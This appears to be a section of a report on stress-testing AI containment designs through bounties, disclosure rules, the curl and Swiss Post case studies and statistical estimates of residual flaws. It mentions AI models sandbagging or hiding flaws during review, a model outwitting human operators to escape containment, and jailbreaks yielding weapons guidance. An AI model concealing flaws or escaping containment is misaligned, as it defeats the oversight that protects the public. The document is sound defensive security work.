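curl decided against requiring a refundable deposit with each report. Stenberg expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought a fee would put off some people with real findings. The deposit would also have to be large. Suppose the reward is $40,000, hunters lose the deposit if the laboratory rejects their report, and an AI writes the report at no cost. A $50 deposit would then deter only people whose chance of success is below about one in 800. To deter someone with a 1% chance, the laboratory would have to ask for about $400. It would also profit from each rejection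 unless it gave the forfeited deposits away.

According to the Linux news site LWN, asking people to disclose their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then they stopped admitting it. Banning them failed because they could open a new account the next day. Opening new accounts also weakens GitHub's limit of four reports.

Invited entry avoids this problem but can miss flaws that uninvited people would have found, and curl's older records help to estimate how many. Its first 69 rewards went to 27 people. The five most successful earned 44 of them, and the other 25 went to 22 different people. If curl had invited only those five, it would have missed 36% of the paid findings, unless one of the five had found the same flaws. It also could identify the best five only because it had let everyone in.

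Requiring proof helps if the organiser can run it. A written account doesn't prove that an attack worked. Stenberg shows a report to curl that included an invented debugging session and a crash that never happened. Even a real demonstration doesn't show that a flaw matters. Anthropic's 45 reports came with working reproductions, but the team judged that 40 of them weren't vulnerabilities. A containment author has an advantage because the design's numbered claims already define which flaws matter.

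Automated checks are the most promising remedy for containment. curl has had little trouble with bad code contributions, because about 200 automatic jobs test each one before a person looks at it. The laboratory could ask hunters to submit a script, run it on a disposable copy of the network and use the recorder to check automatically whether claim 1 has failed. If this eliminated 400 of the 500 reports and kept all 25 valid ones, people would spend 50 hours on triage, or two hours per valid report. A script can't test objections to an assumption, so the laboratory could accept these as one-page arguments that name the assumption, and limit each person to a few.

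As a last resort, the team can stop accepting reports for a while. curl did this for the whole of July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes the relief as almost immediate. The rules for projects that number their own vulnerabilities require a response to some critical ones within 72 hours, but no such emergency arose. curl received only seven reports in the first week of August, one of them valid, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, but by October the maintainers were overloaded again. A containment laboratory that closes its inbox should also stop running capable models until it reopens, because it may otherwise be relying on a broken boundary while someone is trying to report the flaw.

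### The dispute over confidentiality

Security researchers and software companies settled long ago on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a repair or an agreed period. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article for the magazine AI Frontiers, the AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that AI companies have abandoned this compromise. They are writing about jailbreaks, but anyone running a containment bounty has to answer the same questions.

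Their main complaint is about non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). To enter OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a participant has to sign an NDA with no time limit. Anthropic's forbids disclosing jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)" without the company's consent. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and it isn't clear whether someone who has signed may warn the other companies. Anyone who refuses to sign has nowhere safe to report what they found. Posting it publicly would help attackers, and writing to a company may achieve nothing. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and he received only an automatic reply.

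The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and they like to announce that their models have withstood attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a company may be reluctant even to acknowledge a report, for fear that the record could later help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit.

They want companies to make four changes now:

- Let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and tell governments and other affected companies.
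- Publish the rules for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm.
- Share jailbreaks and repairs with one another routinely.

At a later stage, they would like an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected company at once and set a limited period of silence. It would then help finders publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the companies, and release statistics on how long repairs took. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but the tool depends on companies choosing to respond.

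The organisers also have a serious case for secrecy. Publishing a method for extracting weapons information could do harm the same day. There is reason to keep even a "resolved" jailbreak secret, because a reworded prompt may get past the repair, or the original may still work on another company's model. A contract also gives the company some leverage over people to whom it has shown dangerous material. Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks at all, because it thinks repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, though they accept that NDAs address a real risk.

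Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave would both gain from better terms, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. But their main point is right. The danger of misuse justifies secrecy about prompts, methods and harmful answers, but not about how many serious reports a company received or how long it took to act on them. It is also a poor reason to stop a finder from warning another company with the same flaw. The clearing house is harder to judge because it would hold details of every company's unrepaired flaws in one place, so its own security would have to be excellent.

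The laboratory could put the narrower kind of secrecy into its bounty terms:

> You may say at any time that you have reported a flaw, which claim it affects and how severe the judges consider it. We ask you not to publish the method until we have repaired the flaw or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. The judges may extend this period once, by 30 days, if they publish a reason. You may share the method immediately with a government safety institute or with any laboratory that has the same weakness.

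### Testers nobody invited

A bounty hunter who follows the laboratory's terms has its permission, but someone who tests a company's AI without an invitation may be breaking a contract. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service at leading AI companies prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A company could close the researcher's account or sue. Some researchers had already lost accounts without warning or any chance to appeal, and others avoided the riskiest subjects or showed their results only to friends.

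In 2022 the US Department of Justice issued guidelines against prosecuting people for good-faith security research, meaning testing designed to avoid harm and used mainly to improve security. But the guidelines don't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account, they don't bind other countries, and it is unclear whether "security research" includes tests such as checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

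Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so the proposal lets universities or non-profits decide whose accounts deserve protection. Alternatively, a company could keep control of accounts but offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends.

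More than two years later, companies had made little progress on jailbreaks. The table shows the situation in August 2026, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it.

| Company | How an outsider could report a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confidential programme for approved people on weapons; open, unpaid channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Confidential programme for approved people on weapons |
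| Google DeepMind | Excluded from its disclosure programme; feedback buttons in the product |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme |
| SpaceXAI | Excluded from its bounty; an email address |

Anthropic's open channel comes closest to the 2024 proposal. Anyone can use it without an NDA, publish on a date agreed with the company, and warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch. But permission to report a jailbreak doesn't guarantee that the company won't sue or suspend the person who found it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name no company that clearly makes that promise to uninvited jailbreak testers. They also warn that the safe harbours in ordinary security programmes may not apply, because those programmes often exclude jailbreaks. A careful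 tester should therefore ask for written permission before testing.

Safe harbour has narrower limits in containment, because an uninvited tester would usually have to break into a private network to reach the containment boundary. Laboratories should not promise to tolerate such break-ins. They should name the machines that testers may attack, and promise not to sue or ban anyone who accidentally goes beyond those machines, stops at once and reports it.

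### Flaws with no quick repair

curl publishes some flaws before it has repaired them. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled low and medium ones in public from the start, and kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will help to assess reports and check repairs before release. He accepts that attackers get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. For a serious flaw, curl warns the distributors of Linux at most seven days before the release that repairs it, and makes the repair public within the last 48 hours.

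This works because curl can usually repair a flaw in its next release. Flaws in a containment design can take much longer to repair. Suppose a critic shows that experts regularly miss code the model has hidden in a repaired program. The laboratory had assumed that an expert's inspection made those programs safe to run on a connected computer, and it can't train better experts in two weeks. But anyone who uses the design can protect themselves immediately by not running the programs, so they need a warning long before the flaw is repaired.

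A reasonable rule for an author in this position is:

- Publish at once which version is affected, which claim or assumption has failed, how severe the failure is and what users should stop doing. If nobody has built the design, publish the whole report.
- Delay the working method, such as the hidden code that fooled the experts, until there is a repair or 90 days have passed. Tell other laboratories that use the design privately and immediately.
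- Withdraw the design if the failed claim protects people outside the laboratory and no temporary measure makes it true again. Do the same if two repairs have failed, since the design probably needs more than the simple fixes that Babcock and colleagues allowed a sound one.

The delay should end early if a second person independently reports the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, told colleagues that keeping a flaw secret is pointless when widely available tools can find it, because someone else can publish it the next day. Anyone can give a published specification to such a tool.

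An author who wants to keep running the system until it is repaired should first estimate how many failures will happen in that time. For example, a leak that happens 50 times a day would happen 1,500 times during a 30-day repair. Even a small number is too many if one escape could do serious harm. The estimate may also be too low if it is based on past runs, because a model that has found the gap may use it more often.

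The outside judges should decide whether to withdraw a design, using criteria the author published before the review began, because an author who has spent months on a design will nearly always want to try one more repair. The withdrawn text should stay in its archive with a clear notice at the top, because critics have cited it and other laboratories may still be using copies.

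## What the results of a review show

In early 2019 Swiss Post, Switzerland's national postal service, opened a new internet voting system to public review and paid attacks. The law required it to publish the source code, which it did on 7 February, along with technical documents. From 25 February to 24 March it also paid people to attack a working copy, so the results show what readers and attackers each found in the same system.

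### The intrusion test

The copy matched the real system, except that Swiss Post had switched off the automatic blocking of suspicious addresses so that it wouldn't get in participants' way. It offered between CHF 100 and CHF 50,000 for a valid report, from a total of CHF 150,000, and promised not to pursue anyone who kept to the rules. SCRT, a Swiss security company, sorted the reports. The official final report, the Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), gives these figures:

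| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Registered | 3,186 people from 137 countries |
| Logged in | 1,090 people or teams |
| Asked for voting cards to test with | 822 people |
| Sent reports | 80 people, who sent 173 |
| Confirmed | 16 reports, all of the lowest severity |
| Paid | CHF 2,000 in total |

When Swiss Post invited people to attack its e-voting system, nobody broke in, changed a vote or found out how anyone had voted. In *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), Swiss Post announced that around 3,200 international IT experts had attacked the system. But only about a third as many people or teams logged in, and the Chancellery thought some participants were probably interested citizens rather than experts. Swiss Post paid out 1.3% of the reward money.

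### What the readers found

On 12 March, about halfway through the test, Lewis, Pereira and Teague published *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), which described a serious flaw. They had not enrolled in Swiss Post's programme for researchers and had downloaded an unofficial copy of the code.

The system shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server that shuffles them must produce a mathematical proof that it hasn't changed any. That proof is trustworthy only if the server's operator doesn't know certain secret numbers, but the software generated those numbers in a way that let the operator learn them. A dishonest operator could therefore change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Thomas Haines, a cryptographer in Norway, and Rolf Haenni, a researcher in Bern, had each found the same flaw independently.

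In *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, Swiss Post admitted that the flaw was already known in 2017 and that its supplier, Scytl, had not fully corrected it. A retest by someone outside Scytl might have caught the incomplete fix.

Readers had sent Swiss Post 84 findings by the time it published its results. It accepted 28 of them, three as critical. That is a third of the readers' findings, compared with one in eleven from the attackers. One of the critical flaws also affected the older system that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew that system from the vote on 19 May, and Haines, Lewis and colleagues report in *How not to prove your election outcome* that no version ran in that October's federal elections either. The Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* records that the government also commissioned an independent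 review of the older system.

The Federal Chancellery concluded that the most useful reports had come from people who read the code, and suggested considering rewards for such reports in future. Swiss Post later ran an invitation-only bounty that rewarded them. By the time it published *Results from the private bug bounty programme*, it had paid out €49,450, and the confirmed reports included one from Haines about a flaw in the cryptographic protocol.

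### Why the attackers missed the flaws

The shuffling flaw was useful only to someone who controlled a server, and the attackers in the test started without that control. SCRT said the test offered very little opportunity to corrupt votes on the servers because participants couldn't reach them directly, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*.

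Swiss Post pointed out that anyone exploiting the flaw would have needed control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. That made an attack on a real election less likely, but the design was still flawed, because it was supposed to guarantee a correct result even if all but one of the server-side components were compromised. A containment design has to withstand the same kind of threat, since the model is already inside the boundary.

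The rules also excluded some weaknesses from the test. Participants could not attack the cantons or the companies that printed the voting papers, and Swiss Post didn't pay for attacks on voters' own computers or for deceiving staff. The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains that the test was not meant to prove that nobody could hack the system.

Reading has an advantage even when attackers have full access, because a reader can check whether a system's documents agree. Haines and colleagues found that Scytl's security report described a correct version of one proof, while the specification and the software used a different, faulty version. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think that Scytl's formal proof of security for the whole system contained an error, but that proof assumed the shuffle was sound. Vanessa Teague, one of Lewis's colleagues, later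 found a related flaw in an Australian voting system from the description of its protocol, without using the source code, according to iTnews' *NSW iVote system may have been vulnerable to voter fraud at election*.

The attackers found implementation flaws that a cryptographer reading proofs would probably have ignored, such as an outdated web component and weak settings for encrypted connections.

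The comparison is imperfect because several of the readers were specialists in this kind of cryptography, while the attackers were a mixed group. The Federal Chancellery also thought it very likely that publicity about the test had drawn more people to the source code, so the bounty may have contributed indirectly to what the readers found.

But something similar happened again in 2024. Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024) records that nobody got in during that summer's test and that Swiss Post confirmed one minor finding out of four. The finder received CHF 4,500, including a bonus. The same summer, Haines's expert review, *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3* (2024), reported that an adversary could have removed entire ballot boxes from the result without detection. That flaw had been there for several years. Haines added that the software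 was maturing while the specification and the proofs lagged behind. One might expect this if attackers test the software every year and fewer people read the documents.

More access may help testers find flaws. *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* reports that Swiss Post paid a single reward of €500 in that test. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Swiss Post let 20 selected testers examine the system in more detail and paid about CHF 38,000 for six confirmed findings. One was of high severity because it could have made the voting server unavailable. But the number of internet addresses that connected to the test also doubled, so it is hard to tell how much the extra access contributed.

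### What an unclaimed prize proves

Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, argued that a product which survives a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never had a contest. He gave three reasons:

- The rules are usually unfair. Real attackers choose their own methods and targets, while contests often hide the design and define in advance what counts as a break. In the 1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL offered a prize for decoding one file. Nobody won it, although cryptographers broke the cipher repeatedly by other methods.
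- Nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may all have tried the same things, or may not have been competent.
- Prizes are poor incentives. An expert can earn more reliably from paid work, or publish an attack on something widely used.

A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that some people who crack a product won't report it, because they can profit more by waiting until it ships.

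Schneier made exceptions for contests with fair rules. His own team had published the full design of its cipher Twofish and was offering $10,000 for the best criticism of it, with no fixed definition of a win. He still thought such contests could direct research but not measure security.

If a well-paid contest attracts many capable people and none of them finds a flaw, that is evidence that the design is secure, because they had a fair chance of finding one if it existed. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the cost of breaking into it. If a hunter sells the laboratory a working escape for $40,000, breaking the design costs at most about that much. If the reward stays unclaimed although many able people know about it, the cost is probably higher than the reward. Ozment analysed Schechter's proposed market for flaws as an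 auction and found some fundamental problems with it.

The amount of evidence depends on how likely the hunters were to find a flaw. If p is the chance of a serious flaw before the bounty, and d is the chance that somebody would find and report it, then after a bounty with no reports

chance of a flaw = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose the software-repair laboratory puts p, the chance that its design has a flaw, at 50%, and each of its twelve invited hunters has a 10% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If they search independently, d, the chance that at least one of them finds it, is 72%, and finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to 22%. If all twelve try the same things, they do no better than one hunter, so d is 10% and finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw only to 47%. Schneier's objections are all reasons to expect a low d.

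Inviting more people doesn't always raise d. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* presents a mathematical model in which even an unlimited crowd may fail to find a flaw unless some people search for their own satisfaction. In this model, a larger crowd can also lower the chance of finding the flaw, presumably because each person expects somebody else to claim the reward.

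The same work considers planting an artificial flaw in the system. A laboratory could use planted flaws to estimate d. If it secretly adds five flaws to the copy of its network and hunters find four, d is probably fairly high for flaws of that kind. If they find none, their failure to report real flaws is very weak evidence that there are none. But by Schneier's law, the laboratory can plant only flaws it can think of, so this test probably overestimates how well hunters would find flaws it can't think of.

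### Eleven years of review and one weekend

Schneier judges a system's trustworthiness by how much analysis it has received, but that measure can mislead too. SIKE was an encryption scheme meant to resist future quantum computers. Its underlying method dated from 2011, and on 5 July 2022 SIKE advanced to the fourth round of an American competition to choose new encryption standards (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). Within four weeks, Castryck and Decru had posted an attack that broke it.

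The best general attack known before then would have needed roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps to break the smallest proposed version, far more than any computer could perform. Castryck and Decru's program broke that version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. According to Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022), it also broke the strongest version in about 20 hours and solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in less than five minutes.

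The attack relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, according to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*. The theorem was 14 years older than the method it was used to break, but nobody had connected the two. Reviewers had found some warning signs, such as ways to break variants with unusual settings, but they had not broken the version in the competition.

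Researchers broke SIKE during public review, before it became a standard, so its failure isn't a reason to avoid such review. To judge a design, a reader needs to know which fields its reviewers came from as well as how long it has been public. Twenty network engineers may approve a containment design and miss a flaw in the section on the operator that a psychologist would notice immediately.

### Estimating what remains

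Suppose the laboratory runs 300 independent trials of its network and sees no leaks. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after n trials without a leak is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 leak-free trials.

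Even a 1% limit may not be very reassuring. At 10,000 runs a day, it would allow 100 leaks a day.

The rule of three also assumes independent trials, so it is useful for random faults, such as a wipe that occasionally fails, but not for a bounty, where attackers repeat ideas and learn what works. If 300 attempts consist of ten ideas that hunters tried 30 times each, they are equivalent to only about ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 26%. Attackers also choose their methods deliberately, so once someone finds one that works, they can repeat it, and the failure rate may jump from zero to nearly 100%.

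A different method estimates how many flaws reviewers have missed. Two teams examine the same specification without talking to each other. Team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and four are on both lists. Team B therefore found a third of the flaws that team A found. If it found the same share of all flaws, its 10 are a third of the total, so there are about 30:

12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together the teams found 18 different flaws (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves 12 of the estimated 30 unfound. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The estimated total would have been 40 if the teams had found three flaws in common, and 24 if they had found five.

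The estimate is too low if both teams favour easy flaws. Suppose the design also contains 20 subtle flaws that neither team has the skills to notice. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50, with 32 undiscovered. If the teams instead divide up the work, with one studying the virtual machine and the other studying the operator, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high.

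At Swiss Post, the readers found three critical flaws and the attackers found none, so their lists had no critical flaws in common and the formula would require dividing by zero. This suggests that the two groups were looking for different things and that nobody should combine their counts this way. A laboratory that wants a usable estimate should give both teams the same documents, access and time.

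A large number of reports can also reveal very little. OpenAI seems to have learned little from the 1,500 entries in its 2022 ChatGPT contest. The contest probably shows how people respond to an easy task with a small reward, and is weak evidence about a bounty that pays specialists to attack a network. An organiser should still count how many separate causes the reports reveal and how many of those the author didn't already know about.

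### When the AI is more capable than its reviewers

All these estimates assume that the reviewers resemble the attacker. This is roughly true in most computer security, where both are people. But in containment, the attacker may be an AI that can find flaws no human reviewer would find, in which case failed human attempts, however many, would not put an upper limit on its success rate.

SIKE suggests how this could happen without any mysterious abilities. Anyone who knew the right theorem and thought to apply it could have found the weakness. A model that has learned from much of the published literature in mathematics, engineering and psychology is better placed to make such connections than most individual reviewers.

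If a reviewer's time is worth $100 an hour, an unclaimed $40,000 reward suggests that an escape would take a person more than about 400 hours. A model might do the same work much faster, or spread it over thousands of runs if it can pass information from one to the next.

A more capable model has few additional options against hardware with no radio or cable, but it may have many against a human operator or a complicated program. The laboratory should therefore rely less on human review for the parts of a design that depend on outwitting the model, and try to replace those parts with simpler barriers.

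### AI systems as reviewers

Developers can narrow the gap by using AI systems to review the design. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for code, and curl's experience suggests the tools improved quickly over those two years.

AI review tools are still better at finding faults than at judging how much they matter. Most of the faults that Anthropic's OSS-Scanner reported to curl were real, but few mattered for security. Containment designers can partly make up for this by asking the AI reviewer to name which of the design's numbered claims each fault would break.

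AI systems can also be strong attackers. One called GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test in 2026. But if automated tools mostly reword a few tricks, as they seem to have in the retraining experiment, ten thousand attempts may amount to very few independent trials.

There is less evidence about proofs and designs. The empty safety rule in Moon and Varshney's experiment suggests that a specification drafted by a language model needs a separate reviewer. None of these cases shows how well a model can criticise an entire containment design, including its assumptions about people.

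Before it runs a new model in the network, the laboratory could still give the specification to the most capable model it already trusts and ask for flaws, then have an engineer test the suggestions on an empty copy of the network. A similar model inside the boundary could also find any flaw that this model finds.

If the model finds no flaws, the laboratory learns less. The model may lack the ability, or it may be holding back, as OpenAI worried when it included sandbagging in its gpt-oss-20b challenge. Planted flaws help to detect a lack of ability, but they are less useful against deliberate concealment, because a model that recognises them could report only those. Using models from several developers reduces the risk, though models trained on similar data may share blind spots. The laboratory should also repeat the review whenever a more capable model becomes available, because it may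 find weaknesses that earlier models missed.

### Reading the outcome

Before the review opens, an author should write down how they will interpret each possible result, while they don't yet know which interpretation would suit them. The table applies to reviews where the author has recorded who took part, what they examined and for how long.

| Outcome | What it may mean | What to check | Next step |
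|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The design is strong, or hardly anyone capable looked. Most preprints get no comments either | Hours spent, reviewers' skills, and how many planted flaws they found | If they missed the planted flaws, treat the design as unreviewed and pay named experts to read it. If they found most of them, move to the next stage of testing and state which kinds of attacker the design has faced |
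| Minor flaws only | People looked, but perhaps only at the easy parts, as in the Swiss Post intrusion test | Which claims and assumptions nobody challenged | Repair the flaws, then pay specialists to examine the unchallenged parts |
| One fatal flaw | At least one claim is false, and other parts may depend on the same mistake | Whether a simple repair would cure it, and what else relies on the failed assumption | Stop using the design. Publish a new version and repeat the whole review with some new reviewers, or withdraw the design if no simple repair works |
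| Many duplicates | Reviewers have found most of what they are able to find, or they all used the same tools | Whether people working separately, with different methods, reached the same flaws | Repair each shared cause, stop paying full price for repeats, and recruit people from other fields |
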